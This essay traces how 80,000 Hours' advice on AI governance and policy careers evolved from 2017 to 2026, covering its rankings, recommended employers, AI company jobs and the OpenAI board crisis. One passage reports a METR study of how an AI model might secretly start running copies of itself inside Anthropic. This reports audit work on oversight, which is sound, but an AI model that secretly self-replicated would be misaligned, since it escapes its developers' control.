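# How 80,000 Hours' AI governance and policy career review changed, 2017 to 2026

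## The first versions, 2017 to early 2022: research first, with AI companies at the head of the job list

80,000 Hours is a London-based nonprofit that gives free advice on how to do the most good with a career. Its name refers to the rough number of hours in a working life. William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded it in 2011 as part of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of helping others. By early 2026, the nonprofit counted more than 10 million readers and had advised over 7,500 people one to one. It was part of a larger charity, Effective Ventures, until it announced its independence in 2025 (80,000 Hours, 2025). Its largest donor is Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*, Coefficient Giving had provided more than £20 million of the roughly £45 million the nonprofit had received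 by January 2026. The next-largest donor, who is anonymous, gave between £1 million and £2 million.

A career review is an 80,000 Hours article that assesses one line of work: the case for it, its drawbacks, who suits it and where to apply. 80,000 Hours has more than 20 of them and ranks the paths roughly by expected impact. Staff consult experts and advisers, and the website director then decides the ranking by judgement, without a formula, as Arden Koehler, who held that post, explained in the forum thread *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*. One review covers AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions, company rules and norms by which decisions about AI are made. Staff revise such articles in place, so older wordings vanish from the site. Three sources help to date them: copies that staff posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site;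 the website's own archive, which lists articles by month; and update notes at the top of some articles. The archive seems to keep only the latest revision of each article. In April 2024 it listed a February 2024 update of the review, but later copies of the archive show August 2024 instead.

The present text of the review, "AI governance and policy", is usually dated to June 2023, the month 80,000 Hours gives for its first publication, but an earlier review covered the same subject. Todd posted this shorter review, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, on the forum on 9 November 2021. The 80,000 Hours archive also lists a career review under October 2021, probably the same one. Staff were still editing it in December 2021, when they noted that one research centre was hiring, so the version that readers saw in early 2022 is slightly later than the forum post. Much of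 the short review's advice comes from two longer pieces, a guide from 2017 and an article from 2019.

### Why research came first

Miles Brundage wrote the 2017 guide as a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied large questions about humanity's prospects. The guide is undated, but *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview of 6 June, introduced it as recently launched. 80,000 Hours kept editing the guide for years, and its reading list now includes a work from 2022. The guide's argument is therefore better evidence of what 80,000 Hours thought in 2017 than its list of employers is.

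Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* defined AI policy as all of society's decision-making about AI, by companies as well as governments. He separated short-term problems, which were already present, such as liability for driverless cars and algorithmic bias, from long-term ones. The long-term problems would arise, or become much worse, once AI was far more advanced, and included accidents with very capable systems and instability between states. He estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy was specifically about highly capable future systems, and inferred that long-term policy was more neglected and that an extra person would achieve more there. He gave no count of people or projects to support the 10% figure, so it is best read as an insider's impression.

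Brundage then set out four main roles: doing research to analyse strategy and devise solutions, working inside government or industry to negotiate what is feasible and carry it out, advocating for good solutions, and recruiting other people into the field. He put research ahead of advocacy because there were few good proposals to advocate. He told Wiblin that the field knew better than before what it wanted to avoid, above all an arms race in AI, but had nothing "super actionable" to offer. As an example, he described an arrangement under which developers would get the newest breakthroughs or computing power only if they accepted safety monitoring, but he said even that was not fully worked out.

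Advocates who told governments that machine intelligence would give them an edge over rivals, without saying enough about cooperation, could also do harm by helping to start the race that the field feared. Sensational or shoddy work could discredit everyone else's. Brundage expected it to be years before implementing long-term policy became especially critical, and he thought advocacy might eventually be critical too.

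He advised people who preferred practice to research to aim as high as possible in a national government or a major AI company. He saw jobs in state and local government mainly as a way to gain experience, except in prominent places such as California, whose rules others might copy. He told Wiblin that policy staff at OpenAI or at DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, would do much the same thinking as academics, with more direct exposure to what developers were building. He was more guarded about governments. He wanted them to have AI experts on staff, but feared that a government that took charge for national advantage would speed up the AI race.

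Carrick Flynn, who recruited for the Future of Humanity Institute and managed its AI strategy programme, took the argument further later in 2017. He thought the field was held back because its big questions were so tangled and ill-defined that few people could make progress on them. He called this work "disentanglement research", and believed most concrete policy work had to wait until it had produced clearer questions that others could study. Flynn thought nobody yet knew, for example, whether a country should set up a national AI laboratory or whether developers should face strict liability for accidents. He considered guessing dangerous because a law is hard to reverse once passed and an arms race is easier to start than to stop.

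This was awkward for a recruiter, because it meant that most people who wanted to help, including very talented ones, could not yet contribute directly. Flynn advised them to build skills and get into positions of influence, especially in the US federal government, so that they could act quickly once a direction emerged. He acknowledged that the time to act might be very short. That possibility weakens the case for holding back, since decisions with a deadline get made whether or not the research is finished, but it strengthens the case for having people in place early. Flynn has since noted that he no longer endorses the argument.

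### The case for Americans in government

*These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research* (80000_Hours, 2018), published on 30 September 2018, presented ten "priority paths". AI policy and strategy was number one on the list and technical research on AI safety was number two, though 80,000 Hours did not state in its summary that the numbers were a ranking.

Niel Bowerman's *Working in US AI policy* followed in January 2019, according to the 80,000 Hours archive. It grew out of conversations 80,000 Hours had with three senior US officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, and three congressional staffers, as well as outside advisers to government, researchers at AI companies and people at foundations. 80,000 Hours also hired Bowerman as its in-house specialist on AI policy careers.

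80,000 Hours argued that the US government would probably be a key actor in advanced AI, directly or indirectly. It thought one of the main ways AI could go badly was a race in which developers cut corners on safety, and that governments could encourage or prevent such a race, so good outcomes were more likely if more thoughtful people in government understood AI and cared about its long-term effects. It saw room for hundreds of people to build expertise in roles that might one day let them work on the most relevant questions. It also called the path high-risk and high-reward, and said that a person might follow it for a whole career and have little social impact.

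The weak point is the claim that one official can make much difference, which rests largely on officials' own accounts. Most of the mid-level and senior employees interviewed could name a large benefit from their work, but 80,000 Hours acknowledged, in the text as revised in July 2023, that it had been unable to check these stories. The employees also said they had more often helped by stopping a harmful policy than by starting a good one, which is more believable because it is less flattering. This bears on Flynn's advice to wait, because an official can recognise a bad proposal without a full strategy for AI, so a government post could be useful before the research bottleneck cleared.

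The article was for Americans, and it recommended the path particularly to those who had been to, or could get into, a top graduate school in law, policy, international relations or machine learning. It said others might still do well in AI policy, but some of the best long-term US posts would be closed to them.

### The short review and its six jobs

The review that Todd posted in November 2021 was much shorter than either earlier version. 80,000 Hours now gave the path three aims: to share the benefits of powerful AI broadly, to avoid making military competition worse, and to get the groups developing AI to work together on safety. It described research and implementation on this path as being as important as technical safety work, and more neglected. It estimated that 20 to 50 people worked full-time on technical safety, while only a handful worked on strategy or policy with a long-term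 perspective.

It offered six examples of jobs to work towards, in this order:

1. a post at a top AI company such as DeepMind or OpenAI, especially on the policy team, the staff who work on internal safety rules and dealings with governments;
2. research at a think tank, especially the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington;
3. expertise inside the US government, for example at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the National Security Council, the Pentagon or the research agencies of the military and the intelligence services;
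4. research at Chinese think tanks such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology;
5. academic work or a post at a research institute, especially the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began inside the Future of Humanity Institute;
6. an influential position in party politics, especially as an adviser on technology, perhaps starting on the staff of a member of Congress.

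The companies came first in the list, but 80,000 Hours called the entries "some examples" and did not claim to rank them. Further down, it was confident in endorsing only DeepMind jobs in safety, ethics, policy and security, and OpenAI's policy, safety and security teams. It raised wider doubts about company jobs later.

80,000 Hours said that candidates for research posts would typically need to be able to get into a top-ten graduate school in a relevant field. Its first recommendation was a machine learning degree, for those who could enter a top-ten computer science department. Otherwise it suggested law at Yale or Harvard, international relations for future researchers, or strategic studies for people who wanted to put policy into practice. It gave no figures on how graduates of such programmes had fared. The two careers it presented as models did not fit this advice well. Helen Toner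 went from consulting to the charity evaluator GiveWell and to Open Philanthropy, spent time in Beijing, and joined CSET at its founding. Ben Garfinkel went from a Yale undergraduate degree to the Centre for Effective Altruism and then to GovAI, where he became acting director. Neither profile includes a graduate degree, and both people had worked at effective altruist organisations. Judging by these two cases, early membership of a small network mattered at least as much as the school.

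80,000 Hours wrote that until recently it had been hard to enter the field as a researcher without quickly becoming one of its top 30 or so people. Some organisations had begun to hire junior and mid-career staff, and it guessed that posts would continue to open gradually. Policy positions, by contrast, could absorb hundreds of people. If those figures were roughly right, most readers who took this path belonged in government, which was third on the list, and the research posts, second and fifth on the list, were for very few.

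Flynn clearly influenced the rest. 80,000 Hours adopted his term "disentanglement research" and told newcomers to spend their first few years learning, meeting people and doing research rather than pushing for a specific proposal. It cited the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people can each take an action alone, and the person who most overestimates its value is likely to take it even if the others rightly think it harmful.

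### What became of the places it named

CSET is the best evidence in the review's favour. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, left in March 2021 for senior White House posts on technology and national security. That was before Todd posted the review, so the review can't be credited with predicting the move, but it did show that people could go from a think tank into government. In April 2020 Flynn, by then at CSET, and his colleague Saif Khan argued that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands could keep China dependent on imported advanced chips by refusing to sell it the machines that make them. Khan later joined the National Security Council staff. In October 2022, eleven months after the review appeared, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

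It is hard to say how much CSET contributed to that rule. Its researchers had made the case in public and some of them had moved into the administration, but the government had its own security reasons and had been tightening technology controls on China for years. The episode also fits poorly with the advice to hold back, because Flynn and Khan put forward a specific proposal within three years of Flynn's warning against doing so, and the government adopted measures much like it. It is debatable whether this was a success by the review's own standard, since one of the review's three aims was to avoid making military competition worse. Supporters can argue that the controls slow a military rival's access to dangerous technology, while critics can argue that they encourage both sides to think they are in a race, which was Brundage's worry in 2017.

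CSET is hard to count as an independent success for the advice, because Open Philanthropy, the largest donor to 80,000 Hours, also paid for CSET's launch with a $55 million grant. The two organizations drew on the same circle of people. These ties don't make the recommendation wrong, and the people who gave it probably knew CSET well.

Other entries were out of date or soon would be. The Future of Humanity Institute was on the list of recommended organisations, yet by its own account its Oxford faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, more than a year earlier. It closed in April 2024. 80,000 Hours also listed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, under a slightly wrong name, months before the Defense Department folded it into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022. Anyone who had joined the center's staff would still have had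 relevant experience and a successor office to work in, unlike a reader who had waited for an opening at the Oxford institute.

Most of the remaining research bodies survived. GovAI, which had left Oxford by the time of the review, was still publishing in October 2026. The Legal Priorities Project, a group of legal researchers, became the Institute for Law & AI. CSET and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks, still appear in 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, a current guide to this kind of work. The guide also lists RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Epoch AI, none of which the review recommended. The guess that research posts would gradually open up was sound.

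The timetable held up less well. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, a condensed version of the 2023 rewrite, dated the surge of interest in regulating AI to late 2022 and 2023, particularly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Someone who read Brundage in 2017 had more than five years to prepare for that surge, while someone who started from the short review and followed its advice to spend the first few years learning had about one year.

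## The 2023 rewrite and the move to first place in 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in June 2023 80,000 Hours replaced the short review with a much longer one, "AI governance and coordination". 80,000 Hours usually favours problems that few others are working on, and it accepted that the sudden attention to AI would make some readers think AI policy less neglected. But it argued that policymakers had become more open to regulation, which gave many efforts a better chance of success, and that the new attention might not go to the most serious risks.

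The 2023 rewrite also had bolder aims. It kept those of the short review and added preventing the deployment of any system that posed a direct threat of catastrophe, and slowing AI development if progress was likely to outpace safety work. It offered "no roadmap" for achieving these aims, and described many policy ideas as still too vague for a government to adopt.

### Six kinds of work in place of six jobs

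The short review had listed six jobs, mostly at named employers. The rewrite listed six kinds of work:

1. government work, which includes drafting, passing and enforcing AI policy;
2. research on AI policy and strategy;
3. industry work, from policy teams to seats on company boards;
4. advocacy and lobbying, aimed at lawmakers, companies or the public;
5. third-party auditing and evaluation, in which outsiders check AI models and the companies that make them;
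6. international work and coordination, especially between the United States and China.

Government had replaced AI companies at the top of the list, though 80,000 Hours again did not call the order a ranking. In its July 2023 revision of "Working in US AI policy", 80,000 Hours still generally recommended a policy job at a leading AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington.

The rewrite centred on the US federal government, which 80,000 Hours expected to be the most significant player in AI governance for the foreseeable future. It cited Washington's influence abroad and its jurisdiction over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and key parts of the chip supply chain. Washington does have that jurisdiction, and had already used it to control chip exports in October 2022. It was less clear whether it would use the same power on American developers, and 80,000 Hours called the government's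 eventual involvement uncertain in July 2023. The rewrite said little about state governments, mentioning California as a place that might offer some impact and useful experience. California and New York later passed laws on the safety of the most advanced models.

Many of the best federal posts were open only to US citizens or strongly favoured them. For everyone else, 80,000 Hours suggested research, advocacy, or work in Britain, the European Union or international bodies, though it expected these to have less impact on average than US government work. It highlighted Britain's new AI Foundation Model Taskforce, which has since become the AI Security Institute.

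80,000 Hours advised people early in their careers to build career capital before aiming for a specific high-impact job. Career capital meant skills, contacts, credentials and savings that would help them get jobs with more impact later. 80,000 Hours reasoned that nobody could tell which government bodies would matter most for AI in five years. Decisions might move away from the office someone had trained for, but a good network and a reputation for knowing about AI would let people move to wherever decisions were being made. Building career capital takes time, which is a weakness of this advice because 80,000 Hours gave it just as governments were beginning to act. It made an exception for anyone who could go straight into an AI policy job, such as working for a lawmaker who focused on AI.

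The review described three ways to make a career in government. On the standard track, a person enters at a fairly low level and rises by promotion, perhaps moving between agencies. A specialist moves between government and think tanks, companies or universities, and relies on expertise more than seniority. Other people take a government job because they see a chance to do something useful immediately, such as leading a commission. 80,000 Hours advised readers to take such a chance if it came but not to plan a career around it.

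The standard track fits poorly with the July 2023 article, in which 80,000 Hours advised against entry-level jobs in the executive branch because promotion from the bottom was so difficult. It recommended getting a law degree or a relevant master's first, or starting on a member of Congress's staff. It had also become more relaxed about technical credentials. In the short review it had steered future researchers towards top-ten graduate schools, but in the rewrite it said that even a bachelor's degree in computer science was often highly valued in Washington.

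Brundage had put research first in 2017, but 80,000 Hours now warned that several experts thought a lot of AI governance research might prove useless. It therefore advised newcomers to ask experienced policy people and technical experts what was worth studying, and to spend only about a month on independent work unless they had funding or very encouraging feedback. It was also wary of people entering ordinary academic careers in the vague hope of doing important work later.

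80,000 Hours still called developing concrete proposals a high priority. This is compatible with the warning, since a field can produce many papers and few that an official can use. But the experts were anonymous, and 80,000 Hours gave no examples of useless research, so readers could not tell which kinds to avoid. It repeated the warning in its 2026 guide to policy research, explaining that results take a long time to appear, and that even after a government adopts a policy, it is hard to know whether a given paper made a difference or whether the policy was good.

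### How much influence does an official have?

"Working in US AI policy" gives officials' own accounts of their influence, which 80,000 Hours could not check, and a rough calculation. The calculation divides the discretionary budget, the part of federal spending that Congress sets each year, by the number of people at each level of seniority.

The text gives the budget as $1.2 trillion, but multiplying each result in the table by its headcount gives about $1.7 trillion, or slightly less in the first row because of rounding. According to a footnote, the budget had risen to $1.7 trillion in 2022, after the article first appeared. 80,000 Hours evidently updated the table but not the sentence above it. The last column below shows the results using $1.2 trillion.

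| Group | Approximate number | Budget per person, as printed | Budget per person at $1.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal employees except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $520,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Senior Executive Service and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $100 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $300 million |

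The Senior Executive Service is the layer of senior officials just below the president's appointees.

80,000 Hours called these numbers "more of an upper bound" on average influence, because each row assigns the whole budget to one group. The same dollar is therefore counted in all four rows, although an appointee, a senior civil servant and a junior employee can't all fully control it. Superiors limit what each of them can do, and managers delegate. 80,000 Hours also guessed that the method greatly overstates the influence of junior people and understates that of senior people. The guess about senior people is hard to reconcile with an upper bound. If political appointees together control no more than the whole budget, they can't control more than $425 million each on average, though a few people at the top may control far more.

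Even as a ceiling, the estimate only makes it plausible that some federal officials matter a great deal, and doesn't show that an official working on AI would be one of them. Congress decides what most of the money is for, so the official who administers a programme often can't redirect it. 80,000 Hours noted that very few of the 4,000 political posts have anything to do with AI, and that influence over AI policy might not involve budgets at all, since negotiating an agreement between developers costs almost nothing.

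The estimated chance of reaching a senior post is even less reliable. 80,000 Hours used a simple model in which only Washington staff rise to the Senior Executive Service, and concluded that an average employee there would spend 6% of a career in it, but did not show the calculation. The article's own headcounts, about 7,000 such positions and 370,000 Washington employees, suggest about 2%. 80,000 Hours expected its readers to do better than average, particularly graduates of top law and policy schools, but it relied on what people in Washington believed and had collected no data.

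Its estimate of how many people the path could absorb rests on a similar guess. 80,000 Hours wanted at least 20 senior officials who understood advanced AI and assumed that a typical entrant had a 10% chance of becoming one, so it estimated that the path needed 200 entrants. If the chance were 5%, it would need 400.

### The new name and the new rank

By March 2024 the review had a new title, "AI governance and policy". Its author, Cody Fenwick, read it on the 80,000 Hours podcast on 28 March as *AI governance and policy (Article)* (2024). The site's menu from April 2024 lists it under that name in second place, below technical research on AI safety. The review still covered the same six kinds of work.

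At the end of August 2024, in *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers*, 80,000 Hours swapped the rankings of governance and policy and technical safety research, making governance and policy its top-ranked career path. It gave nine reasons for the change.

Some of the reasons for the move concern public events. 80,000 Hours reported a particularly large increase in governance jobs and thought governments were readier to act than a few years earlier. The second claim is easy to check against the international summits, US export controls on AI chips, President Biden's executive order on AI and the EU's AI Act, which all came within two years. The increase in jobs should have been just as easy to document, but 80,000 Hours gave no count, even though it runs a job board. It also saw clear efforts by industry to block policies that would reduce risk, which might give advocates more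 to do. California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful models, was being fought over that week. 80,000 Hours also argued that people in governance positions inside key AI organisations could do much to shape the technology, but it cited no past cases from which readers could judge this.

Other reasons came from what 80,000 Hours had heard from people it knew. Many experts were increasingly excited about technical AI governance, which uses technical expertise to shape policy, for example on computing power or on tests for dangerous capabilities. 80,000 Hours also knew many people with strong technical records who had chosen governance because they expected to make a bigger difference there. This is better evidence than enthusiasm alone, because these people gave up another good option. But 80,000 Hours gave no names or numbers, and people who talk to a careers organisation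 about governance are not a random sample of technical researchers. 80,000 Hours also judged governance to be a less developed field than technical safety research, which is plausible, but it gave no measure of this.

The remaining three are arguments about the future:

- Good governance could reduce several kinds of risk besides AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, including catastrophic misuse, lasting totalitarian rule and the suffering of digital minds. 80,000 Hours thought these might make up most of the possible bad outcomes, but called this highly uncertain.
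- With companies racing, somebody might have to make strategic decisions about the pace of development to give technical researchers more time.
- Even if researchers found a way to make AI much safer, it would probably take rules to get every developer to use it.

The last of these is the most persuasive because it holds even if technical research goes well. But it doesn't settle the ranking, since a rule requiring safe methods is of little use until someone invents them.

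The evidence that is easiest to check, on government action and industry resistance, shows that governance work had become more promising and more contested, but not that it had overtaken technical research. For that comparison, 80,000 Hours relied mainly on the choices of people it knew and its own judgement about future risks. It said technical research was still extremely valuable and would easily be the best option for many people. It also described the boundary between the two fields as blurry, which makes their exact order less important.

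80,000 Hours had a more concrete field to describe by then. When it first recommended governance careers, it recalled, the work had largely meant researching "nascent ideas". The updated review had a new section on policy approaches under active debate, and 80,000 Hours highlighted six of them:

- standards and protocols for evaluating AI models;
- a requirement that companies prepare a "safety case", a structured argument that a model is safe enough, before they deploy it;
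- information security standards, for instance to stop thieves from copying a model;
- clearer law on who is liable for harm;
- compute governance, which uses control over computing power to influence AI development;
- measures to help society adapt.

In 2017, Carrick Flynn had given liability as an example of a question nobody could yet answer. People were still debating it in 2024, but by then they had specific bills and orders to argue over, so readers who preferred drafting and negotiation to open-ended research had more to do.

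### What became of the jobs that barely existed

The 2023 review included two kinds of work, advocacy and auditing, for which 80,000 Hours knew of few openings. Advocacy jobs were scarce because there was no large public movement to reduce the risks of AI, but 80,000 Hours expected growing public interest to create more and suggested that readers start preparing. It thought regulation might create demand for auditing. The 2024 version dropped the remark about scarce advocacy jobs but kept the one about auditing.

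Advocacy did grow, and by mid-2026 it had its own career review, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*, which recommends seven organisations. Some lobby Congress or state legislatures. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology goes to court, and the Future of Life Institute, which predates the 2023 forecast, also grades companies on safety. The organisations hire lawyers, communications staff, lobbyists and people to organise volunteers. Advocates helped to pass SB 53, California's 2025 law on transparency at the largest AI developers, and to defeat a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Both campaigns had many participants, so it is hard to say how much any one group contributed.

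The job market for advocacy is still small. 80,000 Hours called it a niche field and warned that people without relevant experience might struggle to find full-time work. It rated the path "sometimes recommended", a step below the "recommended" rating for technical governance and US government work. 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths*, as it stood in June 2026, labelled technical governance, but not advocacy, a "key bottleneck". Yet 80,000 Hours also cited a survey of AI safety leaders who considered advocacy the most under-resourced part of their field relative to its importance. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from 2026, likewise draws on a February survey of such leaders to argue for more outreach to policymakers. Its author runs a think tank that does this work and asks readers to discount the argument accordingly. The surveyed leaders were already convinced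 that AI is dangerous, so their answers are better evidence of where they think the movement is short of people than of how well advocacy works.

The new review also reversed some of the early priorities. Brundage and Flynn had wanted research to come first because there was little worth advocating. One expert now told 80,000 Hours, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages." In November 2026 Wiblin went further and argued that putting pressure on AI companies was a career in itself, with room for investigators, campaign organisers and specialists who could brief journalists. But 80,000 Hours still warned that one badly run meeting with a lawmaker could make other groups lose their access.

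Auditing grew differently from how 80,000 Hours had described. Its example in 2023 was the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous capabilities before their release. The companies had agreed to this voluntarily, and 80,000 Hours thought the law might one day require it. The testing team later became a separate organisation, METR. In the first half of 2026, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic working out how an AI model might secretly start running copies of itself there. His work was part of a study that also covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and 80,000 Hours described the study in *Landmark new METR report*.

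Later in 2026, METR did a longer investigation at Anthropic, one of the most important AI companies. This was the kind of auditing 80,000 Hours had in mind. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company studying how much AI was speeding up its research, with access to data that almost nobody outside had seen. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, 80,000 Hours reported METR's finding that Anthropic's AI was improving twice as fast as the year before, largely because AI was doing the work. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is when AI systems build ever more capable successors.

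Such work still depends on the companies' consent. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, so outsiders cannot fully judge its conclusions. An auditor with legal powers would be in a stronger position, but lawmakers have been slow to create one. California state senator Scott Wiener's team dropped a requirement for third-party audits from SB 53 to keep the bill advancing through the legislature.

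80,000 Hours was therefore right that auditing would become real work, but the demand it expected from regulation has been slow to arrive. In *Technical governance*, a 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours still expects the number of auditors to grow as governments implement more rules. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads grantmaking on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours in late 2026 that "most of the institutions that need to exist don't exist". He wanted new organisations to evaluate models, investigate accidents and verify companies' safety claims, and said many could get substantial funding if people offered to build them.

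## Policy jobs inside AI companies, 2023 to 2026

In the 2023 rewrite, 80,000 Hours encouraged readers to work on AI companies' policy teams, which had headed its job list in early 2022. It thought policy staff could work out how a company's systems might cause harm, design safety measures and check that they worked. They could also build agreement on good practice, such as strong information security and letting outside evaluators search a model for dangerous behaviour. If governments began to regulate AI, as 80,000 Hours expected, policy staff could make sure their employer complied.

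80,000 Hours thought a management job or a board seat could matter even more. Directors help decide how far a company pursues profit over other aims, which helps set its direction.

80,000 Hours hoped that AI companies would cooperate with one another and with outside groups working on safety. It did not consider this outlandish, because many industry leaders had said they worried about human extinction and some had asked for regulation. But it expected cooperation to take a lot of work, since the companies had huge commercial incentives to build more powerful systems.

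80,000 Hours was less sure about lobbying. If the companies were likely to argue for rules that benefited everyone, lobbying for the companies might be a good choice, since they probably understood the technology best. If their financial interest was too strong, joining an advocacy group funded by donations would be better. Its example was a deliberate slowdown or halt in AI development. Even if that were the best policy, people with close ties to the companies might find it hard to reach that conclusion or say so in public.

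In a separate review of jobs at leading AI labs, also from June 2023, 80,000 Hours guessed that many of the top labs would lobby for measures that reduced the gravest risks. The record since then is mixed. 80,000 Hours later had the impression that companies had been instrumental in President Biden's executive order on AI. But when a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked in October 2026, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). He took this view even though he credits Anthropic with a relatively strong safety culture.

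### The lab review of June 2023

The lab review covered every kind of job at these companies, from research to marketing, and its overall recommendation was "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours based it partly on two surveys. One asked 22 people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that also make AI more capable. 80,000 Hours chose people it considered especially well informed and knew to hold a range of views. Eleven replied, and they disagreed. Because the sample was small and handpicked, the survey is useful for collecting arguments but not for measuring how many experts hold each view.

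80,000 Hours thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", though it was not confident about any of them. It also believed labs often had too few people to write and apply good internal policies, or to work out what to ask governments for, and that readers could fill this gap. When a forum user asked how to choose between the labs, 80,000 Hours said it had no confident view.

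### The OpenAI board crisis and the job board dispute

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Helen Toner, whose career was one of the two models in the short review, was among the directors who voted to remove him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main partner. Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

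80,000 Hours had been right that directors hold great formal power, since few jobs let someone dismiss the head of a leading AI company. But the directors could not sustain their decision when the staff and Microsoft opposed it. Many employees also had a financial stake in the outcome through a pending sale of their shares.

It is less clear that the dispute was about safety. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that an outside law firm had found no sign that the board acted over product safety or the pace of development. Two months later, Toner said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These accounts are compatible, because directors who rely on an executive for the facts can lose trust in him without objecting to any particular product.

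In spring 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people, resigned and complained of a lack of support. OpenAI then dissolved the team. It had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly never gave it access to that much. It also emerged that OpenAI had used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreements existed. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry.

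In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. He argued that the company's conduct, including the exit agreements and the broken promise to the superalignment team, meant 80,000 Hours should not send people to work there.

Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety. But he kept some listings, because he did not regard a listing as an endorsement of the employer and thought some jobs were worth doing even at an organisation with poor priorities. Information security was his clearest example, since even a reckless company wants to stop thieves from copying its models, and everyone benefits if it succeeds. He said 80,000 Hours had already limited its OpenAI listings to jobs in security and jobs working directly on safety.

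By that rule, an ordinary policy job at OpenAI no longer qualified, although 80,000 Hours had endorsed OpenAI's policy team by name in the short review. Barnes's argument about security is also hard to extend to policy staff, because good security is useful whatever the company's motives, while the value of a lobbyist's work depends on which policies the company wants.

### The August 2024 revision

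In May 2024, 80,000 Hours decided to rewrite its lab review, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), because the events of the previous year had made the organization more concerned about these jobs. It published a substantially updated version that August. The recommendation was still "it's complicated", but much of the accompanying advice had changed.

| | June 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
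| Basis | Two surveys, medium-depth investigation | Three surveys, in-depth investigation |
| An advantage found only in this version | A chance to shape the lab's approach to governance, security and standards | High pay and prestige |
| A drawback found only in this version | Strong competition for jobs | Financial and social incentives that make it harder to think objectively about risk |
| Jobs that make AI more capable | Many, especially junior ones, would do no harm | As a rule of thumb, avoid them if speeding up AI is a primary effect |
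| Advice on leaving | "Be ready to switch" | "Be ready to quit" |

The most important change for policy staff is that 80,000 Hours no longer listed influence over the company as a main advantage. It now said that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there. But in the same month it ranked governance work first, partly because people inside AI organisations could do much to shape the technology. The two positions are consistent only if influence comes mainly from having the right job. For example, someone whose job is to write the rules for releasing models has more say over those rules than an engineer who tries to persuade colleagues informally.

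80,000 Hours still favoured four kinds of work:

- technical safety research;
- some governance research and advocacy;
- designing and carrying out company policies for releasing AI systems safely;
- information security.

The review's best evidence in favor of policy jobs at AI companies was Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy", which requires the company to strengthen its safeguards as its models become more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a year, apparently under Anthropic's influence. If so, a few policy staff at Anthropic helped change practice at all three companies. But the rules were voluntary, and a company can rewrite them when they become inconvenient.

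80,000 Hours was more guarded about staff who deal with governments. It thought they often did useful work, but warned in a footnote of a conflict of interest, because they help their employer shape the rules that apply to it and its competitors.

It advised readers to avoid most other jobs at these companies, including sales, communications and operations, unless they trusted the leadership enough to "feel awesome" about the company. It gave little weight to the argument that someone else would do the work anyway. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, the person hired will probably do more harm than the runner-up would have.

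The revised review also said that governments and independent evaluators might hesitate to hire someone who had worked for an AI company, particularly someone who still owned shares in it. This matters more for a policy career than for an engineering one, because governments and evaluators are among the main alternative employers for policy staff.

80,000 Hours told readers who took these jobs to keep savings, friends and intellectual influences outside the company, and to keep asking themselves whether they could still leave. It also told them to watch for changes to their role, because it had heard of companies nudging applicants for safety jobs towards other work. The advice is sensible but hard to follow, because pay at these companies is high and often rewards people for staying.

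Almost all the specific criticism in the revision concerned OpenAI. 80,000 Hours has ties to Anthropic, and it disclosed one of them. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement as a whole had grown too close to AI companies. These ties are a reason to read the revision's comparison of companies with care, but the focus on OpenAI can be explained without them, since most of the public resignations and scandals before the revision had been at OpenAI.

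### From Brundage to Bengio

Miles Brundage, who wrote the 2017 guide, joined OpenAI the following year and left in October 2024, when he was its senior adviser on readiness for highly capable AI. He said he wanted to work on industry-wide problems, publish more freely and be more independent, since it is hard to be impartial about an organisation from inside it. He also wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading lab, nor the world was ready for highly capable AI.

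Brundage still thought OpenAI was a good place for many kinds of work, and he did not tell others to follow him. His experience supports half of his 2017 comparison between company policy staff and academics. Policy staff saw more closely what developers were building, but they had less freedom than academics to write about it.

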